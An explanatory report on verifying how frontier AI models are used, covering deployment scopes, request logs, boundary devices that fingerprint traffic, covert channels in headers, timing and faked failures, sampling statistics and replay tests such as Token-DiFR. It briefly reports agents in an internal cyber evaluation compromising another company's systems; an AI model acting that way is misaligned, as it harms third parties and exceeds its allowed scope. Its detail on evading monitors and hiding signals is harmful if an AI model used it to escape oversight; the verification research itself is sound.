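# Verifying who uses a frontier AI model, for what, and how much

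## Claims about a model's use and the records that could test them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. A developer spends months training the model, which produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The developer then runs it for customers, staff and other programs. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and developers bill by the token.

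Verifying a model's use means checking from outside what people and programs do with it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that several jurisdictions already have binding rules on generative AI, including rules on acceptable uses, and that treaties may follow. In either case, a developer makes claims and an inspector, who may be from a government body or a third party, checks them. Technical papers often call the developer the prover and the inspector the verifier. Under a treaty, a state may take the developer's role and answer for the companies on its territory.

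### Four separate claims

Developers state limits on a model's use in release notes, contracts and terms of service. Together these limits make up the model's deployment scope, which covers who may use it, for what, where and at what volume. A statement of scope usually combines several claims that need different evidence. One is that only certain people or organisations can reach the model. Others concern the purpose of use, the total volume of use, and internal deployment, which is use by the developer's own staff, systems and agents, whether or not the public has access. An agent is a program in which a model takes a series of actions with software tools.

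Each claim can be false while the others are true. A security firm that passed every identity check can still use the model to break into a network without authorization. A developer can serve exactly the customers on its list while running the model for its own purposes at several times the stated volume.

GPT-6 Astra is a real case of restricted release. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and work out attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned a general release, but it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of alpha testers at first. Wider access to that work was to follow through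 Daybreak Blue, a tier of its programme for security work. This claim about access is hard to test because OpenAI gave neither the number of testers nor their names.

The later rules are far more precise. On 30 November, OpenAI's help page for Daybreak offered "reduced refusals" on Astra only within organisations approved for the stricter tier, Daybreak Red. Reduced refusals means that the model turns down fewer sensitive security requests. Individuals could not apply for that tier. Customers had to use the organisation, workspace and API project that OpenAI had approved, and keep to defensive work on systems they owned or had permission to test. They could not resell the access or pass it on to their own customers.

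Even after approval, an administrator must enable reduced refusals for a user or project, and they must also be on for the individual request. A log that records only the account and the model therefore cannot show whether a given request ran with reduced refusals. The rules also change. On 21 November, OpenAI still listed Astra with standard safeguards for every Blue user, but nine days later a Blue user in a Red-approved organisation could have reduced refusals. An inspector needs every dated version of the scope, because a log entry showing such a user with reduced refusals would look like a breach under the earlier version but could be allowed under the later one.

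The claim about purpose has weaker support than the claim about access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the company's controls as identity verification, account security, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations. Identity verification and account security bear on who holds the account, while restrictions and attestations are promises about use. Only monitoring covers what the customer does. The claim about purpose matters because the tiers differ sharply in what they allow. In OpenAI's own test, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a Red-tier model, completed 95.0% of requests for advanced offensive techniques, while the general model GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue access.

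The help page sets no ceiling on tokens. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO used up to 300 billion input and output tokens a month for authorised security work. This claim is unusually complete because it gives a user, a purpose and a quantity, but the figure is OpenAI's own and has no outside check.

Claims about internal use have the least settled form. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo gives the example of a company claiming that the model serving its internal AI research is a specific one that has passed certain tests. Amodo builds equipment for such checks and so benefits from demand for them, but the example is fair. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development after agents in an internal cyber evaluation compromised another company's systems, and a list of approved customers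 would have been irrelevant to that incident.

### The path of one request

Suppose an analyst at an approved organisation asks Astra to look for flaws in the organisation's own code. The request passes through several machines on its way to the chips, and most of those machines keep a record of it.

The records begin on the customer's side, where the analyst's software may keep a copy of the request and the answer. This copy is valuable to an inspector because the developer could not edit or delete it, although the customer could. Many customers will have kept nothing.

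The next step is authentication, in which the developer's system establishes which account is calling. OpenAI requires an identity check and a physical security key for individual Daybreak users. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber, a newer restricted model, send requests with a key tied to an approved project, from a network address on an agreed list. The developer holds the resulting record of the account or key, the time and the address. This record establishes that someone with the right credentials sent the request, but somebody else may have written it, such as a customer of a relay, an intermediary server that pools accounts and passes on requests so that the provider does not see the real user.

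The request then reaches the API gateway, the software that identifies callers, applies limits, forwards requests to a model and logs them. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of cloud systems for language models, describes the gateway as the single point of entry and the security perimeter. The developer can write the usage log here, a stored record of each request's account, time, model, token counts and sometimes content. Some customers have an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers, so an inspector would have counts and times but no text. Whoever administers the logging system can change the log, unless an outside party has fixed its contents beforehand.

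When a Daybreak request fails, OpenAI asks the customer to report the model, the time and a request ID. Because the customer and OpenAI both have this ID, an inspector with both sets of records could use it to match them line by line.

In the network that Cankaya and colleagues describe, encrypted traffic arrives at the data centre's outer router, a gateway at the front of the facility decrypts it, and the internal network carries the request to a computing unit. The answer returns by the same route. Some facilities also encrypt the internal links. The layout helps an inspector because requests from outside have to cross a boundary, where a device could seal a record of all traffic before the developer has time to alter it.

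Behind the gateway, a scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, sends the request to a group of chips, usually in a batch with other customers' requests. Its records would typically cover the job, the machine, the model version and the start and end times. The chips and their servers report load, memory use, temperature and power draw. The data centre's operator, which may be the developer or a cloud company, keeps these records, and its administrators could alter them. Chip readings also do not identify the customer, because they look much the same whichever customer a busy chip is serving. The electricity supplier's meter is one of the few instruments on the site that the operator does not run, but it measures the whole building.

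Finally, the answer returns through the gateway, the system counts the tokens, and the billing software adds them to the customer's account. The developer keeps the ledger, the customer has the invoice, and a bank has a record of the payment. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, as some Daybreak customers do through Amazon's Bedrock, the platform company also keeps accounts. Because several parties hold these records, a bill is harder to falsify than a log. Customers complain about charges for work they never ordered but have no reason to report work that was never billed to them, so invoices can establish a minimum for the developer's total use but not a maximum.

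Even records kept honestly will not agree perfectly. The gateways in *LLMs in Cloud* retry requests when a chip fails, so the chips may do some work twice while the customer pays for it once. An inspector who treated every gap between chip activity and billing as concealment would raise many false alarms.

Two techniques, hash commitments and replay, recur in proposals for making such records trustworthy. A hash commitment is a short fingerprint of data that reveals nothing about the data but makes any later change detectable. If the developer gives the inspector a fingerprint of each day's log that same evening, it cannot later rewrite the log without being detected. The developer can still log a false entry, so the inspector can also use replay, which means running a logged request again to check that the declared model produces the logged output.

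### What an internal request leaves out

A developer's own researcher may send a request through the same gateway as everyone else, using a staff account, but the technology doesn't require this. Staff with access to the weights can load the model directly onto chips set aside for research, and an agent can then call it thousands of times an hour. This use involves no customer, contract or invoice, and may leave no gateway log. The developer holds all the remaining records, which are the scheduler entries, the chip readings and whatever the research software logs. Nobody else holds a second copy to check them against, as they would for a customer's request.

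Even the data centre's boundary helps only in part. Cankaya and colleagues count the company's own offices as outside it, so a request from headquarters crosses the boundary. But an agent running in the same facility as the model need not send anything across until it has results to deliver, and perhaps not even then.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a related warning that a model's capability is harder to monitor when the developer keeps the model secret and deploys it only internally than when it is offered to the public. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that an inspector who tests only public products would miss non-public deployments, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the test traffic and adjust its behaviour.

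Developers can still keep detailed records of internal use if they choose to. OpenAI describes a system of classifiers that checks a model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, both in internal deployments and now in production for Astra-class models. Such a system could record more detail about a few hours of one agent's work than a billing ledger holds about a customer's use over a year. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer's internal systems and staff, could ask to see those records. Only the developer knows at first hand whether they cover all internal use.

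### Four things an inspector has to establish

Baker and colleagues supply the most useful division of the whole problem. Theirs is a RAND working paper that had not gone through peer review, based on a literature survey and 18 expert interviews, and they adapted its framework from that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The developer first reports, in confidence, which large computing clusters it owns and what it does with them. The work it reports is its declared use. The inspector then has four subgoals:

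- 1A: the declared work is what the developer says it is, so that the outputs in the log really came from the stated model.
- 1B: the declared work complies with the rules.
- 2A: the known data centres do nothing else on a large scale.
- 2B: no hidden data centres exist that could do the forbidden work.

If everything on the list of declared work is true and permitted, and no large-scale work is missing from the list, then all large-scale use is permitted. In practice, inspectors need to confirm that a log is true before checking it for forbidden purposes, because they learn nothing about those purposes from a forged log. Baker and colleagues judge a verification regime by the weakest of these three subgoals, since a cheat will pick whichever one offers the best chance of escape. Even excellent log analysis can't make up for missing the work done in a warehouse that inspectors don't know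 about.

The scheme suits claims about volume well, because checking them means accounting for what the chips did. It also suits claims about internal use, provided that the developer has to declare that use like any other work. It suits claims about access badly, because Baker and colleagues write about rules on models, data and code, and the identity of the person behind an account is not a property of any of these. A perfect replay of a request would prove which model produced the response but not who sent the request. To establish who sent it, the inspector needs evidence from outside the data centre.

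The framework also covers only "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. This threshold was chosen to avoid intruding on small users, and because the methods rely on sampling and estimates that cannot detect small violations. The paper acknowledges that dangerous uses of a frontier model may need far less computing than that.

### Why the inspector might be a machine

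The records that would settle these questions are among a developer's most sensitive. They include the weights, the code and the private requests of customers, some of whom are defending government networks. No American company would let a Chinese official read them, nor would a Chinese company let an American official do so. The inspector also needs to keep its exact tests secret, because a developer that knew them in advance could tailor its records to pass.

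The proposed solution is an automated inspector, an AI system that examines confidential records in a sealed facility and releases only an agreed verdict. Each side would put its material in, and neither side's people would see the other's. Baker and colleagues describe two ways to build the enclosure. One is Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that opens encrypted data only to a specific program that both parties have examined beforehand. The other is a small computing cluster whose physical security both parties can confirm, and which lets in a lot of information but lets out very little. Limiting the output to "pass" or "fail" leaves almost no room for a covert channel, a hidden way to carry information inside traffic that looks ordinary.

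Parts of this exist. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined on hardware of the first kind, although Baker and colleagues expect current versions of that hardware to be vulnerable to hacking. The AI inspector is much less developed. Baker and colleagues mention it as one option alongside fixed, pre-written tests and human examiners, and note that humans would pose more confidentiality problems. That is a reason to prefer an AI inspector to human examiners, but it leaves open how well an AI system would judge what it reads.

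### An invented declaration

The following declaration is an invented, fixed example for showing what each kind of evidence could and could not catch.

> A developer declares one site with 200,000 AI chips, each able to produce 2,000 tokens a second. The site serves 5,000 vetted organisations, only for defensive security work. It produces no more than 20 trillion tokens a day, including internal use.

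The chip count and the rate come from Cankaya and colleagues, who use them to estimate a worst case for a large cluster at full load. Both are assumptions, not measurements from a real site. Multiplying them gives 400 million tokens a second, or about 34.6 trillion a day. The capacity and the ceiling both count the tokens the model writes but not those it reads.

The declared ceiling is therefore about 58% of the site's capacity. The remaining 14.6 trillion tokens a day correspond to about 84,000 chips, which may be idle, held in reserve for busy hours, or used for something the developer has not mentioned. If the 5,000 organisations shared the ceiling equally, each could use 4 billion tokens a day. NATO's reported peak is about 10 billion a day, including input tokens, so the hypothetical customers' usage is heavy but plausible.

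The same comparison shows roughly how precise the measurements would have to be. A 1% error in a count of 20 trillion tokens is 200 billion tokens, enough to hide twenty users of NATO's size. One such user would occupy about 58 of the site's 200,000 chips even if all its tokens were output, far fewer than the thousands of chips at which Baker and colleagues begin to count.

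## Design studies: sealing a record of all traffic at the data-centre boundary

Only the developer writes an ordinary usage log. Even if the developer commits to a hash of the log each night, it can leave out a request beforehand, and the hash of an incomplete log looks like any other. Several design studies therefore hash the traffic on the network cable, where a device can cover every request and answer whether or not the developer logs them.

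Cankaya and colleagues give the most detailed design, which they call a Secure Gateway Device. It aims to make it infeasible to send the results of undeclared work out of the data centre without leaving a record, but it does not prevent such work inside the data centre.

### Where the device sits

Networks carry data in packets, each with a payload that holds the content and a header that holds addresses and other control information. The device sits just behind the gateway that decrypts incoming traffic, so the requests and answers it handles are readable. Where a facility also encrypts its internal links, the device fingerprints the encrypted payload, and the developer keeps the keys so that the payload can be decrypted for a later check.

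Every link to the outside needs this treatment, including links to the developer's own offices. A large site would probably use many devices, perhaps one for each group of several thousand chips, because tracking every connection in one place would take too much memory.

The inspector worries that the developer will slip results past such a device in a form that the fingerprint doesn't cover, while the developer worries that the device will leak customers' text and company secrets to the inspector.

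### Cleaning headers and timing

The fingerprints cover only payloads, so data can still be hidden in the headers, where network rules let each computer choose some fields freely. One such field is the port number, which identifies the conversation a packet belongs to. A sender who picks port 5000 for "no" and 5001 for "yes" transmits one bit with each connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. When the data centre opens a connection itself, it can typically choose among some 28,000 ports, so each connection can carry about 15 bits.

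A component called an active warden closes this channel by overwriting every such field. It sets padding to zero and puts random numbers where the network needs unpredictable values, because an attacker who can predict those values could hijack a connection. It keeps a table of old and new values so that replies still reach the right place.

Whoever chose those random numbers could hide a message in them, so the two parties generate them together. Each side's machine draws a list of numbers and sends the other side a hash commitment to that list. Once both have committed, they reveal the lists and combine them bit by bit. Neither side can control the result, because each fixed its numbers before seeing the other's. The warden then uses the combined numbers in strict order, and both sides can check its output against them.

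The developer could also signal through the pauses between packets, so the device holds all packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. The developer can still signal through the number of packets sent in each window. A fast link can carry up to 625,000 small packets in 10 milliseconds, so the number sent can convey about 19 bits per window, or roughly 1,900 bits a second. The order of packets from different conversations could carry far more. Cankaya and colleagues propose fixing both the number of packets per connection in each window and the order of the connections. Only the opening and closing of connections could then carry a signal.

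### Two parties and no shared chip

The cleaned traffic passes through a hash processor, which computes one fingerprint for each group of packets and sends it to the inspector over a dedicated optical fibre. The inspector relies on this processor to work correctly, but the developer has good reason to distrust it, because it handles everything the developer's customers write.

The protection is a passive optical splitter on the fibre, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light and contains no electronics. It gives the developer an exact copy of whatever goes to the inspector, so the developer can recompute each fingerprint and confirm that nothing else is travelling with it. The fingerprints also pass through a timing device that the developer controls, which prevents the processor from signalling through delays. A second splitter behind that device lets the inspector check whether the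 developer altered anything. Both sides receive each fingerprint at almost the same moment, so they can date it independently.

This arrangement avoids the need to find a chip that two hostile states both trust, which may be impossible. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip-checking methods by Ilhan and colleagues, who concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A manufacturer can plant a flaw in the silicon, and nobody can patch it afterwards. With the splitters, each party has to trust only its own machines and the physics of glass. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* extends the principle to a whole inspection system, in which the parts that hash, compare and release information are as small as possible and separate from the powerful machines that re-run a model.

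### Answering a challenge

The inspector now holds a long list of dated fingerprints and can demand the data behind any of them. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each fingerprint covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If the answers to two prompts are 120 and 70 tokens long and leave one after the other, the first fingerprint covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The next fingerprint starts with the remaining 40.

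The developer keeps a table of which prompts and parts of the answers went into each fingerprint. When the inspector challenges the first fingerprint, the developer looks up both prompts and supplies them along with the answers. A computer rebuilds the 150 payloads exactly as they left and hashes them. If the hash matches the fingerprint on file, the rebuilt payloads are the data that crossed the boundary.

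The number of packets per fingerprint is a compromise. A single fingerprint for a whole month would take almost no storage, but checking it would mean re-running a month of work. One fingerprint per packet makes checks quick but creates a privacy problem. A hash normally reveals nothing about the data, except when the data has few possible values. A model's vocabulary has around 200,000 tokens, so an inspector could hash every possible one-token packet in advance, then look up each fingerprint to read the model's answers.

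Longer passages are safer because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with length. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an inspector with a chip as fast as those that mine bitcoin could try every combination of almost four tokens in a month. Real sentences are more predictable than random strings, so if only about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each word, the limit rises to seven. The researchers recommend at least ten tokens per packet, or a fingerprint that covers about 100 packets at once. Unpredictable details in the payload, such as exact times, would also stop the inspector from guessing its contents.

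Storage is affordable even on a high estimate of the data to be kept. A service that streams its answers may wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, all of which the developer must keep to reproduce the fingerprint. At that size, the invented site's 20 trillion tokens a day would fill about 1,460 petabytes a year. The drives would cost about €26 million at the price Cankaya and colleagues assume (€500 for 28 terabytes), which is small for a site with 200,000 AI chips. Keeping customers' text for a year may be harder to accept than the cost. Customers with Zero Data Retention pay for their text not to be kept, and an inspector cannot challenge a record that the developer has deleted as promised.

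### The sealed audit room

To answer a challenge, the developer has to supply a customer's private text and, for a replay, the model's weights. Both go to a sealed audit room, the kind of enclosure an automated inspector would work in. Cankaya and colleagues leave the room's design to others.

Baker and colleagues divide control of the testing facility between the parties. The inspector supplies and operates the machines, so it knows that the tests are genuine. The developer controls the space around the machines, where it blocks radio signals and stray cables, checks that nobody carries out a storage device, and watches what appears on the screens. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, prefer a data centre on neutral ground that the parties build, maintain and guard together. A second facility in another country could repeat a disputed check. That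 arrangement better protects the result from pressure by one government, but a developer would have to send its most valuable files abroad.

Inside the room, the machines first rebuild the packets from the challenged record and compare the fingerprint to establish that the developer has supplied the true record. They then replay the request on the declared model. Finally, the automated inspector can read the text and judge whether the use was allowed. The material is then deleted. Harack and colleagues point out that every rule has to be a test that software can run, though the software may be an AI system that reads text.

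Each pass-or-fail verdict carries one bit, so 3,200 verdicts could reveal at most 400 bytes. A dishonest inspector could try to encode a secret in the pattern of passes and fails, but it would have to report failures that never happened, and the developer could dispute these because it holds its own copy of each record. If the room issues only one verdict for the whole batch, that verdict can reveal at most one bit, but the inspector will not know which record failed.

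*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also plans for rooms without any outside connection. Its fallback is zero-knowledge proofs, if they mature enough. These show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

### How many checks are enough

Nobody could re-run everything a large site does, so the inspector checks a random sample. Suppose that a fraction p of the records is false. One random check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on an honest record. The probability that k checks all land on honest records is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability of catching at least one false record is:

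1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 0.1% and k at 3,200, this comes to 96%. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the site, so sampling suits very large data centres. If each check covers 150 tokens, 3,200 checks cover 480,000 tokens, or about four minutes of output from one chip at the rate assumed for the invented site. A real replay takes longer because it also has to process the prompts and the earlier parts of each answer.

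| Share of records that are false | 300 checks | 3,200 checks | 15,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 0.02% | 6% | 47% | 95% |

The inspector can also use the formula to find an upper limit on the false share, p, after n checks without a failure. At 95% confidence, the limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is very close to 3/n when p is small. A clean run of 3,200 checks therefore puts the false share below about 0.094%. The 95% means that a developer with a larger false share would have passed all the checks less than one time in twenty, not that the developer is 95% likely to be honest.

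If the invented site's 5,000 customers had equal shares, each would account for 0.02% of the total traffic. With 3,200 checks, an inspector would have slightly less than an even chance of noticing that the developer had misreported all of one customer's traffic. If the misreporting continued for ten days, with 3,200 new checks each day, it would go unnoticed only about once in 600 times. A brief or rare prohibited use would not give the inspector these repeated chances to detect it.

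These figures assume that the inspector chooses records at random and that the developer does not know the choice before the device has fingerprinted them. They also assume that a missing record counts as a failure, since otherwise the developer could discard incriminating ones. Finally, they assume that the list of fingerprints is complete, because the inspector cannot sample traffic that bypassed the device.

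The calculation also assumes that a check always exposes a false record. If replay detected only half of the false records checked, the 96% would fall to about 80%. Combining answers in one fingerprint helps the inspector, because one false answer spoils the whole group. A developer that scatters short false answers through its traffic would spoil more groups than one that packs them together.

Cankaya and colleagues argue that repeated successful checks can make the inspector confident that no hidden work took place, because the developer would have had neither the time nor the free chips for it. This holds only if the declared work keeps the site nearly full. At the invented site, every record could pass while the 84,000 spare chips did undeclared work, as long as the results stayed inside or were small enough to smuggle out.

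### What can still get out

A developer could smuggle out small messages by faking hardware failures. A chip failure cuts an answer short, and the developer could encode a number in the timing. From the failure rate that Meta reported when it trained its Llama 3 models, Cankaya and colleagues estimate about 96 failures a day at a site of 200,000 chips. Each could carry about 13 bits, for a total of roughly a thousand bits a day. That is enough for a sentence or two, but copying a large model this way would take longer than recorded history. A sentence could still reveal the result of some computations that run for weeks, such as which of several designs works best. The largest remaining channel is the text of the model's answers, where a developer could hide far more until replay becomes exact.

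The design does even less about incoming messages. Prompts, images and files can contain almost anything, so the developer's staff could hide instructions to a secret program in an ordinary-looking request. The device would fingerprint the request, but a reader might not notice the instructions. A warden could reword incoming prompts while keeping their meaning, though this might make the answers worse. Cankaya and colleagues leave such rewording for later work.

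The design also depends on the device being the only way for data to leave the building. Radio waves, signals on the power line and even changes in heat can carry data out of a building that the developer controls. Someone has to inspect the site, seal it and keep watching it, which the gateway proposal does not cover. Harack and colleagues say this would take inspectors to confirm which hardware is installed, tamper-evident seals, sensors on the equipment, and control over everyone who enters. Repairs are particularly difficult because AI chips break often and each replacement is a chance to bring in something new. At 96 failures a day, supervising repairs could require a permanent team of inspectors.

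The device has not been tested in hardware. A Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, and Cankaya and colleagues' deliberately pessimistic estimate is that a site with 100,000 chips would send out around 8,000 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, however, because other engineers have built header-cleaning devices that handle 100 gigabits a second. The German stock exchange, Deutsche Börse, uses dozens of network taps to timestamp its traffic, in a market where some traders have tried to hide what they do. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They do not yet know whether the combination would survive a determined attack, and they call for specialists to attempt one.

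### Digital perimeters and taps inside the cluster

Harack and colleagues use a broader term, the digital perimeter, for any boundary that data cannot cross without the inspector noticing. It can take four forms. The first is an air gap, which has no outside connection, with couriers carrying encrypted files. The second records all network traffic, as in the gateway design. The third encrypts all outgoing data at the exit with keys from both parties, so that neither can read it without the other. The fourth combines this encryption with the traffic record.

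An air gap would prevent a site from serving customers online. Joint encryption suits a finished model that should stay locked until it has passed its tests, but customers need answers they can read immediately. That leaves the traffic record for a site that sells access to a model. Harack and colleagues suggest nesting several such records, with one at the edge of the site and others around groups of chips, so that a cheat would have to defeat at least two independent devices.

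They also warn that even an inspector who sees all the data crossing a perimeter will not know its full meaning. They are more concerned about models that use outside tools such as the internet, because these can move data in both directions in ways that may be impossible to verify. This gap is serious in 2026 because Cankaya and colleagues designed their device around customers who send requests and receive answers. An agent inside the data centre may open hundreds of connections of its own, and the web pages it reads may have changed by the time of a replay.

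Baker and colleagues would place their taps inside the cluster, on the links between racks, servers or individual chips. The taps would record random samples of the passing data, including the small programs that tell the chips what to do. They could therefore detect undeclared work whose results never leave the building, which a boundary device cannot do.

Taps inside the data centre have to record far more data than taps at its boundary. A tap between servers may have to handle around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. All outgoing traffic from the 100,000-chip site comes to about 40 gigabytes a second in the pessimistic estimate. Links between individual chips are roughly ten times faster than those between servers, and tapping them would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary hardware. If traffic between chips were encrypted, the inspector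 could not read the recordings unless the developer disclosed its keys. Even with readable data, the inspector would have to work out whether the recorded instructions match the program that the developer declared, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

The boundary is the better place to start checking customer use, because tapping there takes fewer devices and records requests and answers that a person or an AI system can read. Taps inside the cluster matter more for checking internal deployment. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* treats taps in both positions as options that engineers could add to any existing AI data centre.

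The studies differ on how soon this could work. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort, though they see many open questions about doing this at scale. Baker and colleagues expect such methods to remain open to circumvention until research has made substantial progress. Both predictions could be right, because a device could work long before it is secure enough for a treaty to rely on.

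### Pilots by Amodo and Lucid Computing

Two companies have begun to build parts of these systems. In an account from the second half of 2026, Amodo describes a pilot that combines network taps with replay on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, along with separate work on hashing packets and designing taps. The account includes no measurements.

Lucid Computing, a startup, has set up a testbed where outsiders can attack verification equipment. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the first version fits monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each and tests three claims, including one about where the computing takes place. An independent team at the host institute plans the attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and the parties agree beforehand to publish the results even if the equipment fails. This is a better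 test than a manufacturer's own demonstration, because the attackers do not answer to the company that built the system. The account describes the plan but does not report any attack results.

Lucid Computing also offers researchers free use of a site in Sunnyvale, California. The company's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* lists one installed cabinet there and does not guarantee any AI chips. Neither company has published evidence that a boundary device can withstand a hostile operator.

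Cankaya and colleagues argue that even a single server can represent a large site fairly well, since a bigger installation mostly needs more of the same hardware. That is plausible for hashing and cleaning headers, but a test on 16 chips can't show whether inspectors could keep a building with 200,000 chips sealed while technicians come and go every day. Some of the wider design has not been tested in a laboratory. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of the system overview, invites readers to find flaws on paper first.

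### The sender is missing from the fingerprint

If the seal around the site holds, an inspector can establish that no traffic crossed the boundary unrecorded. When the analyst asks Astra to look for flaws in a piece of code, a sealed record would preserve the text of the request, the answer and the time.

The fingerprint would not establish the analyst's identity, because it leaves out the header, which contains the network address. The device also sits behind the developer's own gateway, so any account name in the payload comes from the gateway or the customer, and a false name would still receive a valid fingerprint. The text would not necessarily show whether the analyst's employer owned the code or meant to break into someone else's system.

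## Laboratory tests: did the declared model produce the logged outputs?

A fingerprint taken at the data-centre boundary shows that a certain text crossed it, but not that the declared model wrote it. A developer could serve customers with a cheaper, compressed copy of the model, record the full version in its logs, and use the chips it saved for undeclared work. It could also alter the answers to carry hidden data. Replay in the sealed audit room is meant to detect both, but this is not easy because the same request does not always give the same text.

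### Why the same request gives different text

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. A setting called the temperature controls how often the draw picks a token other than the highest-scoring one. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting number called the seed, so an inspector who knows the seed can repeat the draw.

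Rounding is harder to repeat. Chips store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of other requests in the same batch, which changes from moment to moment on a busy server. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few parts of the network, and other customers' requests can affect which parts those are. Rounding differences are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output then follows from that token.

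*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They ran one request 1,000 times through the model Qwen-3-235B at a temperature of zero, where chance should play no part, and got 80 different answers.

Answers to the same prompt tend to diverge at only a few points. For *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the answers as a tree that forks wherever two answers diverge. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation. When the team ran Llama 3.1 8B on its own machine, the share was 99.8%. They attribute much of the difference to conditions on a shared service, such as changing load.

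An inspector can avoid most of the trouble by having the replay computer read the request and the logged answer together instead of generating a new answer. In one pass, the computer calculates the model's scores at every position, given the logged text up to that point, so an early mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons. Reading is also about three to five times faster than generating, because the chip can work on all the positions at once.

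### Token-DiFR: scoring the mismatches

The inspector still has to decide which mismatches rounding could explain. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, relies on the way that much current software draws its tokens, known as Gumbel-Max sampling. For each token i in the vocabulary, the software takes the logit ℓᵢ, draws a random number gᵢ, and computes

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where T is the temperature. The token with the largest z becomes the next token of the answer. Each g comes from the Gumbel distribution: the computer draws a number u between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(−ln u). With noise of this particular shape, every token wins exactly as often as the model's probabilities say it should.

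An inspector with the seed can regenerate every g. Only the logits can then differ between the two computers, and on honest runs they differ only by rounding. The score for each position is the gap between the inspector's winner and the token in the log:

score = z(inspector's token) − z(logged token)

Suppose that an answer begins "The function is" and the temperature is 1. These numbers are invented:

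| Next token | Logit ℓ | Noise g | Total z | Score if this token is in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 5.0 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0 |
| vulnerable | 4.2 | 1.05 | 5.25 | 0.05 |
| correct | 3.0 | −0.40 | 2.60 | 2.70 |

The inspector's computer chooses "unsafe". If the log has "vulnerable", rounding is a plausible explanation because the two words were almost tied. If the log has "correct", rounding is a poor explanation, and another model or setting may have produced the answer.

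However, one bad token proves little. Software usually picks each token from only the most likely candidates, and even in honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the inspector's copy would have excluded about four or five of every 10,000 logged tokens. Token-DiFR therefore caps extreme scores, averages all the scores over many tokens, and compares that average with averages from honest runs on trusted machines.

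### What the tests found

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each answered 2,000 prompts from a public collection, with up to 512 tokens per answer. Some runs were honest but used different chips, a different number of chips or different software. Others contained a deliberate fault. The most important fault for an inspector is 4-bit quantisation, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, making the model cheaper to run but somewhat less accurate.

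The researchers measured success with the AUC, which is the probability that a faulty batch of text scores worse than one generated as declared. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation from 300 tokens with an AUC of 0.9993.

An inspector who may accuse a government or a company needs a stricter measure, so the next table shows performance only at thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. The "8-bit cache" fault compresses the model's working memory of the text so far, and the last column covers runs at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

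| Tokens examined | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Wrong temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

So many tokens are necessary because a compressed model writes mostly the same text as the full model. With the same seed, the 4-bit copies chose the same token as the full model 92% to 93% of the time, while most honest runs matched it 97% of the time or more. A single sentence from the compressed model may therefore be identical to what the full model would have written.

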